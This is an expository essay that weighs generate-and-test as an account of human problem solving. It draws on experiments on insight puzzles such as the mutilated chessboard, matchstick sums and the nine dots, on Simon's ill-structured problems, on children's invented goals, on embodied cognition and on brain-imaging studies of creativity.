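Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, tested separately how people generate hypotheses and how they evaluate them. In the first of two versions of the experiment, 86 students saw eight fishing lures, each made of two shapes, and learned which ones had caught a fish. The hidden rule was that a lure worked if its bottom shape was pointed. Half the students had to explain each result, and the other half only described the lure. All of them then stated the best rule they had found,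 and afterwards rated how well each of six possible rules, including the correct one, explained the evidence.

Students who had explained the results were better at coming up with broad, abstract rules like the correct one, but when shown such rules, they rated them no differently from the other students. Explaining therefore seems to have changed which candidates the students thought of, but not how they judged them. An earlier experiment by Elizabeth Bonawitz and Thomas Griffiths found the same pattern using a simple hint instead of explanation. People who fail to solve a problem may therefore still be able to recognise the solution.

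### Trying a tool in the head

In these experiments, people mostly list their candidates or choose among them. In 2020 Kelsey Allen, Kevin Smith and Joshua Tenenbaum studied people who could also try an action and see the result. In their Virtual Tools game, players usually have to get a ball into a target area on a screen. They pick one of three objects and place it in the scene, and objects in the scene then fall and collide as they would in the real world. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the player can try again.

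Very few of the huge number of possible placements work, but people solved most of the levels and needed between four and five attempts on average. Allen and her colleagues compared people with a program that works in three stages.

- It samples a tool and a position, favouring places above or below objects that can move.
- It simulates the result several times, with small random errors, and tries the placement in the game only if the simulated result looks good enough.
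- It learns from real and simulated results, so that later samples resemble the placements that came closest to the goal.

The program also needed between four and five attempts on average. Across levels, its number of attempts correlated with people's at about 0.7, so roughly the same levels were hard for both. When the researchers removed any one of the three parts, the program matched people less well. Without the preference for movable objects, it wasted effort on empty space. Without simulation, it tried placements in the game that it could have rejected beforehand. Without learning from its results, it kept proposing placements like those that had failed. The researchers built in the preference for movable objects themselves, so the match shows that such a preference would help explain people's speed, but not where people get it.

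The program also shows why human candidates are hard to count. It may simulate and reject several placements before each one it tries, and an observer who counted only the attempts would miss the rejected ones. Similarly, a chess player who lists three moves may have rejected others too quickly to report them. If so, the three moves are the output of a small generate-and-test loop. We cannot tell from such lists how much of the selection came from recognition and how much from fast rejection.

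The lists do show that most of the selection happens before a person has anything to report. Narrowing 30 legal moves to three supplies about 3.3 of the 4.9 bits needed to choose one, which leaves 1.6 for the deliberate comparison that people can describe. This is efficient when the right move is among the three. But if people mostly think of options that were valuable or frequent in the past, the right one may never come to mind when a familiar-looking situation requires something unusual, and comparing the three more carefully will not help.

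## Insight and changing the representation of a problem

Sometimes a solver's representation of a problem leaves out every solution. People can fail at such a problem for half an hour and then solve it within seconds because they see it differently. Psychologists call the sudden solution an insight and the stuck period before it an impasse. These cases are the hardest to explain as generate-and-test, because the solver seems to succeed by switching to a different set of candidates.

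### Restructuring

The Gestalt psychologists, most active in Germany between about 1910 and 1935, thought that insight distinguished real thinking from habit. ("Gestalt" is German for shape or form.) Their theory grew out of research on perception. A line drawing of a cube can suddenly flip, so the face that looked nearest now looks farthest away, although no line has moved. Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, explain that the Gestalt psychologists expected thinking to follow similar laws. In their view, a solver succeeds by restructuring the problem, which means seeing its parts in a new relation to one another and to the goal.

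Max Wertheimer illustrated a change of representation with a triangle whose two equal sides meet at a right angle. If these sides are each 6 cm long, a pupil who has learned that the area is half the base times the height will start to calculate the length of the third side and the height above it. Another pupil turns the triangle round, sees that it is half of a square with 6 cm sides, and immediately gets 18 square centimetres, without trying more formulas than the first pupil.

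Wolfgang Köhler looked for the same thing in chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1914 and 1917. He put a banana out of reach of a chimpanzee called Sultan and left two sticks in the enclosure. After a few minutes, Sultan joined the sticks together and pulled in the banana. Köhler took this as evidence that some animals solve problems by grasping how things are related. He objected that Thorndike's cats had little chance to do so, because they could not see how their cages worked. But another of Köhler's chimpanzees, Koko, progressed only intermittently, according to Ormerod and Ross in *Modelling insight as a creative domain*.

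Karl Duncker asked people to think aloud as they solved problems. In his best-known problem, a doctor can destroy a patient's stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do this also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. People rarely thought of this immediately. They first settled on a general aim, such as keeping the rays away from healthy tissue, making that tissue less sensitive, or weakening the rays on their way in. Each aim restated the problem and suggested specific proposals, such as sending the rays down the oesophagus to avoid healthy tissue. Only the aim of weakening the rays on their way in led to the solution.

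Duncker also showed that experience can get in the way. He asked people to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf. Kaplan (1988) reports in *AHA!* that everybody solved the problem when the tacks lay beside the box, but only 42.9% did when the box contained them. Duncker thought people saw a full box only as a container. Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg later gave people a picture of the materials with the tacks in the box. When every item had a written label, 95% used the box in their first solution, compared with 65% without labels. The labels made no new action possible, so they must have affected which actions people thought of.

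These experiments show that the way people see a problem affects whether they solve it, but not how they arrive at a better way of seeing it. Öllinger and Goel describe the Gestalt psychologists' ideas and language as sometimes vague and hard to formalise.

### The mutilated chessboard

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black published a puzzle about a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares cut off. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the 62 squares that remain?

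Dominoes can cover a complete chessboard in 12,988,816 ways, so it seems reasonable to look for a covering when two diagonally opposite corner squares have been removed. The solver lays down dominoes until no more fit, takes some up and tries again. The best attempts leave only two squares uncovered, so they look like near misses.

The colours of the squares show that no covering exists. A domino always covers one black square and one white one, because neighbouring squares have different colours. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. The solver can reach this conclusion without examining any arrangements.

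Counting colours doesn't always show whether dominoes can cover a board. Suppose someone removes the two black neighbours of a white corner and two white squares elsewhere. Thirty squares of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the isolated corner. The new representation therefore suits Black's puzzle, but a solver with a different board might have to find another.

In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the puzzle as a test for programs that prove theorems. Resolution, a standard method of automatic proof, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board to solve McCarthy's formulation. Short proofs exist if the program can introduce extra variables, but it then has to find useful ones. Proof assistants can easily check the colour argument once a person has supplied it.

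### Searching for a representation

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon used the puzzle to study insight in their 1990 paper *In Search of Insight*. One of their participants, a graduate student in chemical engineering, worked on it for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. Kaplan and Simon thought that people like him were searching among arrangements of dominoes, when they needed to search among representations of the board.

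The researchers varied how easy it was to notice that the squares alternate. One group got a blank grid, another a coloured one, and a third a grid with the words "black" and "pink" written in alternate squares. A fourth group got the words "bread" and "butter", which naturally form a pair. The four puzzles are logically identical, but the people with the blank grid took the longest and needed the most hints, while those with the "bread" and "butter" grid were the fastest.

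Kaplan and Simon also found that successful solvers paid attention to what stayed the same from one failure to the next, a heuristic they called noticing invariants. Solipsys' *The Mutilated Chess Board*, a web page about the puzzle, places the insight at the discovery that every attempt leaves two squares of the same colour uncovered. Once 30 dominoes are on a board without its white corners, the two squares left are always black. Someone who notices this is likely to ask why, and the answer proves that the dominoes cannot cover the board.

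A failed attempt therefore provides more information than the critic's verdict that the board is not covered, because the position also contains the clue. But many other things also stay the same from one attempt to the next. Every attempt uses flat dominoes and leaves an even number of squares uncovered, and neither fact helps. Kaplan and Simon admitted that the invariants a solver notices may not be the important ones, but they considered the heuristic "a vast improvement over blind trial and error search".

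*What makes an insight problem?* raises doubts about how far this extends beyond the chessboard problem. Noticing invariants requires several failures to compare, but some puzzles are solved in a single move, and a person may not try anything before finding it.

### Relaxing constraints and splitting chunks

Stellan Ohlsson developed a different explanation, in which a new problem reminds people of old ones and they bring along assumptions that do not apply. In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) proposed two ways in which persistent failure can change the representation. People can drop an assumption about what is allowed (constraint relaxation) or split a familiar pattern, called a chunk, into its parts (chunk decomposition).

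They tested this with false sums in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The task was to make each sum true by moving one stick. Twenty students had up to five minutes for each problem, and later solved a second set of the same types of problem.

| Type | False sum | Solution | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | IV = III + III | VI = III + III | 40 s | 33 s |
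| B | I = II + II | I = III − II | 155 s | 38 s |
| C | III = III + III | III = III = III | 300 s (the limit) | 10 s |
| D | XI = III + III | VI = III + III | 140 s | 42 s |

In ordinary arithmetic, nobody can just change a number, but people solving type A problems soon realise that they can do so here. Type B also requires changing a plus sign into a minus. Type C requires giving up the idea that an equation has a calculation on one side. Knoblich and colleagues predicted that the more of the equation an assumption governs, the harder it is to drop, and solution times followed this order. Type D tests the second mechanism. It requires dropping only the same assumption as type A, but the solver has to see the X as two separate sticks, which people rarely have reason to do, and slide one to make a V.

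A second experiment with 38 people and new sums gave similar median times of 43, 126, 300 and 104 seconds. The theory also predicts the large gains in the first experiment's second set, since an assumption someone has dropped should stay dropped. But the students learned the answer to any problem they failed, so somebody who has just seen III = III = III may solve IV = IV + IV in ten seconds by remembering the trick.

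These results are hard to explain by the number of candidates. The sum III = III + III contains only 13 sticks, and a simple program could try every sensible move almost instantly. The students had five minutes, and at least half of them failed. The moves they needed were few and easy to make, but their generators did not produce them.

Ormerod and Ross object that the solver would have to switch off knowledge of arithmetic to find the answer but use the same knowledge to check it. This seems answerable, because the generator and the critic can use different parts of that knowledge. A student can stop expecting a calculation and still know that three equals three. Their more serious objection is that dropping a wrong assumption enlarges the set of possibilities without indicating where to look. Someone who has never seen an equation with two equals signs will not find one in memory by dropping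 an assumption.

### The nine dots

Nine dots form a three-by-three square. The task is to draw four straight lines through all of them without lifting the pen or going back over a line. Only about 5% of people succeed within ten minutes.

One solution starts at the top left. The first line goes down the left column and continues one space below it. The second runs diagonally upwards through the middle dot of the bottom row and the right-hand dot of the middle row until it is level with the top row. The third returns along the top row to the start, and the fourth runs diagonally through the centre to the bottom right.

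Gestalt psychologists thought the nine-dot problem was hard because people see the dots as a square and keep their lines inside it. In 1981 Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba tested this explanation by giving people a line that already went outside the square. Öllinger and Goel report that the line did not help.

In 2001 James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed that people choose lines in the nine-dot problem by hill climbing. In their model, people compare the number of dots a line would cross off with the average needed per line, which is the number of dots remaining divided by the number of lines remaining. They look for other kinds of line only when none of the obvious ones would cross off enough dots.

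Suppose a woman draws her first line along the top row. With nine dots to cross off in four lines, she needs at least 2.25 dots per line, and she gets three. She now needs two per line, and gets two by going down the right side and two more by going back along the bottom. She seems to be doing well until the last line, which can cross off only one of the two remaining dots, the centre and the middle dot of the left column.

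The correct solution crosses off three, two, two and two dots, while hers crossed off three, two, two and one. The scores for the first three lines are the same, so they give her no reason to leave the square. To foresee the problem, she would have to plan all four lines in her head, which few people can do.

Knowing that the lines must leave the square is not enough to solve the nine-dot puzzle. Ormerod and Ross describe an experiment in which people who already knew this tried the puzzle again. Most still took several attempts, and many never solved it. Trina Kershaw and Ohlsson concluded in 2004 that at least three difficulties combine: the dots look like a square, people assume limits on the lines, and planning several lines overloads memory.

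Several experiments have compared the two theories. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich used matchstick sums that take two moves to solve, and found that the need to change the representation strongly affected how many people solved them, while heuristics had hardly any effect. *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* used a puzzle to which neither theory had been applied before. It found some support for both, but the need to change the representation predicted performance better. This second result is more valuable because matchstick sums offer little intermediate progress to measure, which favours the theory of representational change.

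In another puzzle, 16 matches form five squares, and the task is to make four squares by moving three matches. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* tested 168 people on it. A hint that narrowed the search and a hint that suggested a new representation each had little effect alone, but together they raised the success rate. As with the nine dots, a person needs a representation that includes the solution and also has to find the solution within it.

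### Where new representations come from

Kaplan and Simon's theory suggests, in reply to the Gestalt psychologists, that restructuring may itself be generate-and-test, with representations as the candidates. Duncker's own records somewhat resemble this, because people proposed one general aim after another and rejected those that did not lead to a solution. However, the reply only renames restructuring unless it explains where the candidate representations come from.

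Kaplan's 1988 program, AHA!, is an early attempt to model the candle problem. It is a network of units that stand for objects, their uses and possible actions, such as attaching the box with tacks. Related units strengthen one another and rival units weaken one another until the network settles. The program then proposes the most active action. If that action fails, Kaplan suppresses its unit and lets the network settle again. With separate units for the box and the tacks switched on, AHA! found a useful idea on its fourth try. With a single unit for "box of tacks" on instead, it took ten tries. When that single unit was strongly active, the program got stuck after eleven tries. Human success rates followed the same order. But Kaplan had built both ways of seeing the box into the network, so the program only had to switch from one to the other.

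In 2017 Anna Fedor and colleagues applied a model inspired by evolution to the problem of planting four trees so that each is equally far from the other three. This is impossible on flat ground but possible if one tree stands on a hill. Their program stores patterns that represent candidate solutions in a population of neural networks and repeatedly copies the better ones with variations. Like people, it did better after suitable training and hints. The researchers suggest that unconscious thought during an impasse works similarly, which is close to Campbell's claim that discovery is blind. The results show that such a process can solve an insight problem, but they give little evidence that people's brains use it. The patterns must also have been able to represent height from the start, because otherwise no variation could have produced the hill.

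Ormerod and three colleagues tried to avoid supplying the answer in this way. Their 2024 program, PRODIGI, extends the theory of the nine-dot problem.

1. It draws lines that make enough progress, as people do.
2. When it can find no more of them, it has reached an impasse. It then compares its earlier lines to see which properties varied, such as length, angle and direction, and how much progress came with each.
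3. It tries new values of these properties, including longer lines than before. Some of these leave the square.

PRODIGI performs much like people on the nine-dot problem and, like many of them, may never find the solution. It never derives the general principle that lines can extend outside the square. If people work the same way, they can solve the puzzle without the insight that textbooks attribute to them.

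Ormerod and Ross describe PRODIGI as the only working model they know of that does not contain information about the solution from the start. This is true in that its programmers did not instruct it to draw longer lines. But it has no visual system, so they gave it a list of properties to inspect, which included length. In the chessboard problem, the equivalent list would include the colour of the squares left over, which is most of what a person has to discover.

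New representations can also come from outside the solver. In the eight-coin problem, people have to move two coins so that each of the eight touches exactly three others, and the solution involves placing coins on top of others. Ormerod and Ross describe a participant who discovered that the coins could be stacked while absent-mindedly tidying them into a pile. Kaplan and Davidson (1989), in *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects*, explain the benefits of putting a problem aside without assuming that the solver keeps working on it unconsciously. The solver forgets some of the failed approaches, and an unrelated event may bring a useful idea to mind, as the rising bath water did for Archimedes. They also warn that experiments on such breaks seem to contradict one another.

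The reply also seems to lead to a regress. A generator of representations must itself represent the possibilities somehow, whether as a list of properties or as patterns in a network. If that representation leaves out the useful option, the solver needs a third level to change it, and so on. In practice the regress can end at something fixed, such as the features that human vision picks out automatically, but much of the explanation then depends on that fixed level. A theory of insight has to explain why the solver could notice alternating colours or the length of a line, and generate-and-test doesn't explain that.

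Whether the loop explains much at the higher level also depends on how many representations people try. Criticism matters a lot if they usually go through several bad ones, but if the first new representation is usually right, the main thing to explain is how they produce it. The evidence is thin, partly because people may not notice or report the ones they reject. In one recording of every stick movement in the five-square puzzle, most participants searched and got stuck several times before they finished, which at least suggests that a single flash of insight is not the usual pattern.

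### Testing a new way of seeing

A new representation is slow to test, because the solver normally has to search within it. If one in 20 new representations is useful and each takes three minutes to try, finding the solution will take an hour on average. If three minutes' work with a useful representation succeeds only 30% of the time, the average rises to 200 minutes, because the solver often gives up the right idea and has to come back to it. People working on the nine-dot problem may be making this mistake when they draw lines outside the square, fail, and go back to drawing inside it.

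Testing a solution would take much less effort if people could rely on a feeling of being right. People often report an "Aha!" when an answer comes suddenly and seems obviously correct, and in many experiments these answers are right more often than others. Ormerod and Ross argue that this comparison can be misleading. Nobody can have an "Aha!" about an answer they never reached, so when blanks count as failures, they lower only the success rate without an "Aha!". Suppose 36 of 40 answers with an "Aha!" are correct, and the other 60 problems produce 30 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 20 blanks. The success rate is 90% with an "Aha!" and 50% without, but the 50% rises to 75% if the blanks are left out. People who guess when time is running out also lower the success rate without an "Aha!".

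An "Aha!" feeling can also accompany wrong answers. Psychologists call these false insights. Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson (2022), in *Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving*, found that even on matchstick problems, which were designed to require insight, the feeling was not associated with correct answers when people had no hints. Hints changed this only partly.

The feeling is also a doubtful sign that somebody has restructured a problem. In 2018 Margaret Webb and colleagues found that people reported more insight on anagrams, and even on ordinary problems that supposedly require no insight, than on classic insight problems. However, *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) found that chess experts solved the mutilated chessboard more successfully than others but had a weaker "Aha!". This would be expected if the feeling depends on how much a person has to restructure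 the problem, since chess players already know the colours of the squares well.

A false insight about the chessboard does little harm, because anyone can check it by counting the black and white squares. A doctor who suddenly sees all of a patient's symptoms as signs of one disease may feel just as certain, but she still has to order tests to check the diagnosis.

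## Whether the loop explains flexible problem solving

The case for generate-and-test as a theory of human problem solving rests on a short argument:

1. People solve unfamiliar problems.
2. To solve an unfamiliar problem, a person has to produce candidates and recognise a good one.
3. A system that does both can solve unfamiliar problems.
4. Generate-and-test therefore explains how people solve them.

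The first premise is true, though people also fail at many such problems. Sarathy (2018), in *Real World Problem-Solving*, gives the example of Apollo 13, when engineers and astronauts had to fit one spacecraft's air-cleaning canisters to another's life-support system. They did it with a sock, a plastic bag, the cover of a flight manual and a lot of duct tape. In his everyday example, a person with lint on their only suit and no lint remover wraps duct tape round its roll, sticky side out, and rolls it over the cloth.

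The example of the key cut from a lock's marks shows that the second premise is too strong. Calling the finished key a candidate that happened to be right would make "producing candidates" mean little more than arriving at an answer.

The third premise needs qualifying, because the British Museum algorithm both proposes and criticises solutions but is too slow to be practical. A system solves problems in a reasonable time only if its generator is good enough, and a theory should devote much of its explanation to how people come to have such a generator.

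Even with better premises, the conclusion would not follow, because two systems can do the same thing in different ways. Deep Blue and Kasparov both found excellent chess moves, but Deep Blue searched far more positions. The psychologist Griffiths, in *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, compares birds with jet aircraft. Aerodynamics limits how either can stay in the air, but birds propel themselves by flapping their wings and jets use engines.

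### Three readings of the claim

The comparison with flight suggests that "people solve problems by generate-and-test" can mean at least three things.

- **The task reading:** any solver, whether a person or a machine, has to reach a possible answer and have some way of telling that it is right.
- **The process reading:** people's minds go through these steps, producing candidates, checking them and discarding those that fail.
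- **The parts reading:** one mental or neural system produces the candidates and a separate one checks them.

The process reading can be true even if the parts reading is false. A language model that proposes an answer and then checks it uses the same network for both, and a person might do the same. The argument from the four steps supports only the task reading, so the process and parts readings need evidence about people.

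### Is the claim empty?

One could describe a pocket calculator as proposing 56 for 7 × 8 and accepting it. If every process that ends in an answer counts as generate-and-test, the theory is compatible with anything people might do, so it explains nothing.

This is a fair criticism of the task reading, which is nearly true by definition. The reading can still be useful, since the formulas for the effort a search takes or the effect of a bad critic apply to any solver that meets their assumptions. But we can't tell from the formulas which solvers meet them.

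The process reading can be tested, because some observations, such as an absence of rejected candidates, would count against it. The calculator rejects no candidates, and neither does a person who works through DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT without a mistake, so the process reading is false of that person on that puzzle. Recordings of other people contain plenty of false starts. The theory becomes hard to refute only if its defenders explain every missing candidate by saying the person rejected it too quickly to notice. They then need indirect evidence, such as the comparison of people with programs in the Virtual Tools game.

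A second test is to change the standard and see how the search changes. Suppose a woman thinks of presents for her brother and stops at the first that costs less than $50. If half of her ideas meet this limit, she needs two on average. If a quarter of them cost less than $25, lowering the limit to $25 should raise the average to four. If she instead thinks of a present under $25 immediately, the limit has changed what she generates, and checking explains little of her success.

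It should also be possible to change how well people generate candidates without changing how well they judge them, or the reverse. In Brockbank and Walker's study, for example, students thought of better rules after explaining the evidence but rated rules no differently. Separate effects like this support the process reading, but they do not establish the parts reading, because the same system could generate and judge candidates at different times.

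### Does the generator do all the work?

*The troubled mind* (Schulz, 2018) starts from the idea that thinking of the right hypothesis is often much harder than choosing among hypotheses. In a lecture, Schulz asked her audience what was behind a rectangle in a picture. Infinitely many answers fitted what they could see, yet they all settled on the same one. If people generate candidates this selectively, a theory that they propose candidates and check them seems to leave out the interesting part, which is how they come up with the candidates.

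Some invented success rates illustrate how much the generator and the critic can each contribute. A solver whose candidates are right half the time, with no critic, solves 50% of problems at the first attempt. A solver whose candidates are right 5% of the time solves only 40%, even with a perfect critic and ten attempts. So a good generator can matter more than a good critic. But with a perfect critic and five attempts, the first solver would solve 97%.

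The critic raises the success rate by a larger factor when a problem is unfamiliar. If the same solver's candidates are right only 10% of the time, five attempts with a perfect critic raise the success rate to 41%. This is about four times the original rate, whereas on the easier problems the rate did not quite double.

Defenders of the loop can also partly explain why the generator is selective. The option-generation experiments suggest that frequent and previously valuable options come to mind first, and Dennett would trace a good generator to earlier rounds of selection. These explanations are reasonable, but they are theories of memory and learning that have to be added to the loop. The process reading is therefore incomplete, but the objection doesn't show that it is false.

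### The architect's house

Criticising a solution requires a standard, and outside the laboratory people often start without a clear one. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed the conditions a problem is supposed to meet to count as well structured. They include a definite test that a machine could apply, a problem space that can represent every situation the solver might consider, and accurate predictions of what each action will do in the world. The solver must also be able to use all this with a practical amount of computation.

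Simon uses house design as an example of a problem that fails these conditions. The client mentions some needs and a budget, and the architect multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Nobody can list in advance every structure and material the architect might consider, which could include a geodesic dome, camel hides or ice. Predictions about the finished building are also unreliable. For example, the owners of some Frank Lloyd Wright buildings found that their roofs leaked.

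According to Simon, the architect turns the problem into a series of smaller ones. The idea of a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, and the structure brings to mind a roof, walls and utilities. When she reaches the heating, she remembers that it should keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. This gives her a definite test for comparing fuels and ways of distributing the heat. At each moment she is working on a fairly well-structured problem, while she keeps remembering more goals, constraints and options.

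Simon found the same pattern in a description from the 1920s of how the British navy designed a battleship. The naval chiefs first set the speed, guns and armour they wanted. Specialists in engines, torpedoes, signals and other areas then joined in turn, each with a fairly definite task. About fourteen departments helped settle the final details, and they took conflicts between their requirements to a round-table conference.

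Simon acknowledges that this method has drawbacks. A later decision may violate a requirement that an earlier one met, and the architect may overlook an important requirement. The order of work also affects the result, since an architect who starts with the front of the house will design a different building from one who starts with the rooms.

Simon concluded that ill-structured problems need no new kind of mental process. He thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that all problems are ill-structured, and that people have formalised some of them for a solver. Critics could reply that the formalising is then the real problem solving. Simon repeated his and Newell's earlier answer that, if this were so, only the first of a series of similar problems would be difficult, because the solver could reuse its formulation for the rest.

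This is a good answer for chess, where players who have known the rules for years still find new positions hard. It is less convincing for matchstick sums, where the hardest type became easy once people had seen it, so most of the difficulty does seem to have been in formulating the problem.

### Goals that people invent

Simon's architect creates many of her own tests, but someone else gave her the goal of designing a house. People also set themselves goals that serve no obvious purpose, such as crossing a room without touching the floor.

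In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) studied this in 38 four- and five-year-olds. In one room, pencils stood in a cup within easy reach, and others hung high on a wall. In another, a box of stickers lay at the centre of a spiral path on the carpet, and a child could walk straight to it. Each child did one of the two tasks as a favour to the experimenter and the other as a game. When helping, 82% did the task the easy way, but when playing, 66% made it needlessly hard, for example by jumping for a pencil or following the spiral.

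The children adopted an unnecessary rule and then followed it efficiently, rather than acting at random. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall during play reached straight up for it, and of the 12 who did not run straight to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral. Some added rules of their own. One walked the spiral backwards, and another went round it five times.

The experiment is limited evidence that children invent goals. The researchers had provided the spiral and the high pencils, and had suggested playing a game. The difference between helping and playing was also clear only for the stickers. With the pencils, 13 of 19 children took the hard option when playing and 7 of 19 when helping, a difference that could be due to chance.

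Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, argue that even foolish or unachievable goals are valuable because they contain information that helps people think and plan. For example, a child who decides to cross the room without touching the floor has a reason to notice which chairs are close together. She can reject a plan that leaves a gap, and may find a use for a cushion that she would not otherwise have looked for. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, point out that theories of learning often take goals as given, although a person's goal affects how they represent situations, possible actions and results.

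A defender of generate-and-test could treat goals as candidates too. The child might think of several games and pick the one that seems most fun. This is possible, but it requires a test of what makes a goal worth having, and "fun" explains little unless we can predict which games a child will enjoy. Without such a test, the objection affects even the task reading, because a solver cannot recognise a right answer until it has a goal. The loop can still describe how the child pursues her goal once she has chosen it.

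### Finding what is relevant

Simon's account of the architect depends on her memory supplying the right fact at the right time. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that explaining how this happens is much harder than it looks. Almost anything a person knows could be relevant to a question, as a fact about plants might be to a question in astronomy. How well a belief is supported, or how much it simplifies a theory, also depends on everything else the person believes. But each step of an ordinary computation depends only on the few symbols it is working on. Fodor doubted that any series of such local steps could pick out what is relevant from everything a person knows.

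The person with the linty suit can't realistically find the solution by checking every combination of facts they know. If they know 100,000 facts and the solution combines two of them, there are about five billion pairs, and checking them all at ten a second would take nearly 16 years.

The best reply I can construct from Simon's theory is that memory works like an index, so the solver does not have to check everything. He describes a mechanism that detects familiar features of the current situation and retrieves what the solver has stored under them. Such an index can be fast, since seventeen yes-or-no questions are enough to find one entry among 131,072.

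But an index finds only what someone has filed under the features they notice. A person may have stored duct tape under repairs and parcels, with no link to clothes. They can still think of the tape by describing lint as something that sticks, but the index does not explain how they find the right description.

People are also not as good at finding what matters as Fodor's argument may suggest. Simon's architect sometimes overlooks an important requirement, and people looking at a full box of tacks often fail to see that the box could be used as a shelf. A theory of human thought therefore has to explain a mixture of successes and failures, which is easier than explaining a procedure that always finds what matters.

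Language models often bring in a relevant fact from an enormous range of subjects, and they run on ordinary computers, one small step at a time. This is strong evidence against the claim that no mechanical procedure can find relevant facts in this way. It does not explain how people find them, since nobody can yet fully explain how the models select what is relevant, and human memory may work differently.

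Fodor's objection applies to any theory that explains thinking as a series of local computations, so it is not a reason to prefer another such theory to generate-and-test. But it shows that the process reading does not explain how candidates, and the facts needed to judge them, come to mind.

### Thinking with jars and tiles

People sometimes get from their surroundings what they do not get from memory. Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau (2014), in *Diagrams, Jars, and Matchsticks*, go further and argue that solutions arise from the interaction between a person and the objects they handle. In their view, psychologists have wrongly assumed that thinking happens entirely in the head, partly because their experiments stop people from using their hands.

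In the 2-4-6 task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1960, the experimenter has a rule for sequences of three numbers and says that 2-4-6 follows it. Participants propose other sequences, hear whether each one fits, and announce the rule when they feel sure. Many suspect "even numbers going up by two" and try 10-12-14, which fits. But the rule is "any increasing sequence", so such trials never expose the mistake. Only about 20% of people find the rule.

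In a 2008 version, participants typed their sequences into a spreadsheet that immediately graphed each one. They were twice as likely to find the rule as people who used a similar program without the graph. Those who succeeded with the graph were less likely to propose exact arithmetical rules. Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau suggest that the sequences people try may lead to the hypotheses they state, whereas psychologists usually assume that the hypotheses come first.

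The result shows that an external aid such as a graph can greatly improve performance. People still proposed sequences and heard whether these fitted, so the result does not show that they stopped proposing and checking. The graph may simply have given them a better representation for generating hypotheses.

In a second example, people have three water jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and must measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice. After five problems with this solution, most people working on paper keep using it even when a shorter one exists. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, they miss that 23 − 3 is enough. People who worked with real jars at a sink also learned the long method, but were more likely to switch to the short one. They also did better on a problem that only the short method could solve.

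The researchers credit the direct link between seeing and acting. Effort may also play a part, because an unnecessary pouring step is more trouble at a sink than on paper, which gives people a reason to look for a shorter solution.

The best reply to their general view is that people can generate and test with their hands. Someone who has to make a word from the letters L, N, A, O, I, T and E might push the tiles into TONAL and then see TOENAIL. Each arrangement is a candidate, which the person tests by looking at it. Simon allowed for this in 1973. His architect builds models to see relations between parts of the design that she could not see in the plans, and his proposed mechanism responds to features of the surroundings as well as of memory.

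This reply saves the process reading only if that reading no longer requires candidates to exist in the mind before a person acts. It also stretches the word "candidate", because someone who idly moves the tiles and then recognises a solution never proposed it. In such cases there is a critic but hardly a generator. The view also counts against a version of the parts reading that puts both parts inside the head. But Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau report that handling objects can also lead people in unproductive directions.

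### Looking for a generator and a critic in the brain

Neuroscientists have studied two networks of brain regions to test something like the idea that separate parts of a system propose and criticise solutions. The default network is active when people remember or imagine things, so researchers have suggested that it generates ideas. The executive network is active in tasks that need concentration and control, so it might evaluate them.

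Lloyd-Cox, Chen and Beaty (2022), in *The time course of creativity*, analysed brain scans of 168 people. In some trials, participants had to think of a creative idea, and in others they did an ordinary task about the meaning of words. The researchers divided each trial into an early, a middle and a late phase, and trained a program to use the activity in each brain network to tell the two tasks apart. If the program did this well for a network, that network was presumably doing something specific to creative thinking.

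For the default network, the program's accuracy was most closely related to the quality of people's ideas in the early phase, while for the executive network this relation was weakest early on and grew stronger later. This pattern would be expected if people first generate an idea and then evaluate it, and Lloyd-Cox and colleagues call it tentative evidence for separate stages.

They also found that, in the early phase, the program could tell the tasks apart better from the executive network than from the default network. This fits less well with the idea that the executive network is only a critic, because a critic should have had little to do before there was an idea to judge. *Default Mode and Executive Networks Areas* also reports that both networks are involved while people generate ideas.

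People may also evaluate ideas as they form. In *How Subjective Idea Valuation Energizes and Guides Creative Idea Generation* (2022), participants were quicker to produce the ideas they preferred. This could be because sensing an idea's value helps people produce it, or because people come to like ideas that occur to them easily. *Subjective valuation as a domain-general process in creative thinking* supports the first explanation with a brain-imaging study. While people were producing ideas, activity in brain regions that respond to value also reflected how much they liked those ideas.

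Differences between people give some support to the distinction between generating ideas and criticising them. *Semantic associative abilities and executive control functions predict novelty and appropriateness*, a study of 1,509 people, links the novelty of ideas to the ability to make associations and their appropriateness to executive control. But these are qualities of the finished idea, and either a good generator or a good critic could improve both, since a critic can reject dull ideas as well as useless ones.

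Brain damage may be better evidence, because it can show what happens when a part stops working. Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease Onto a Common Brain Circuit*, combined 36 brain-imaging studies, which had 857 participants in total. Creative tasks activated very different places from one study to the next, but in 86% of the studies these places belonged to a common circuit. The places in this circuit all tended to become less active when the right frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, became more active.

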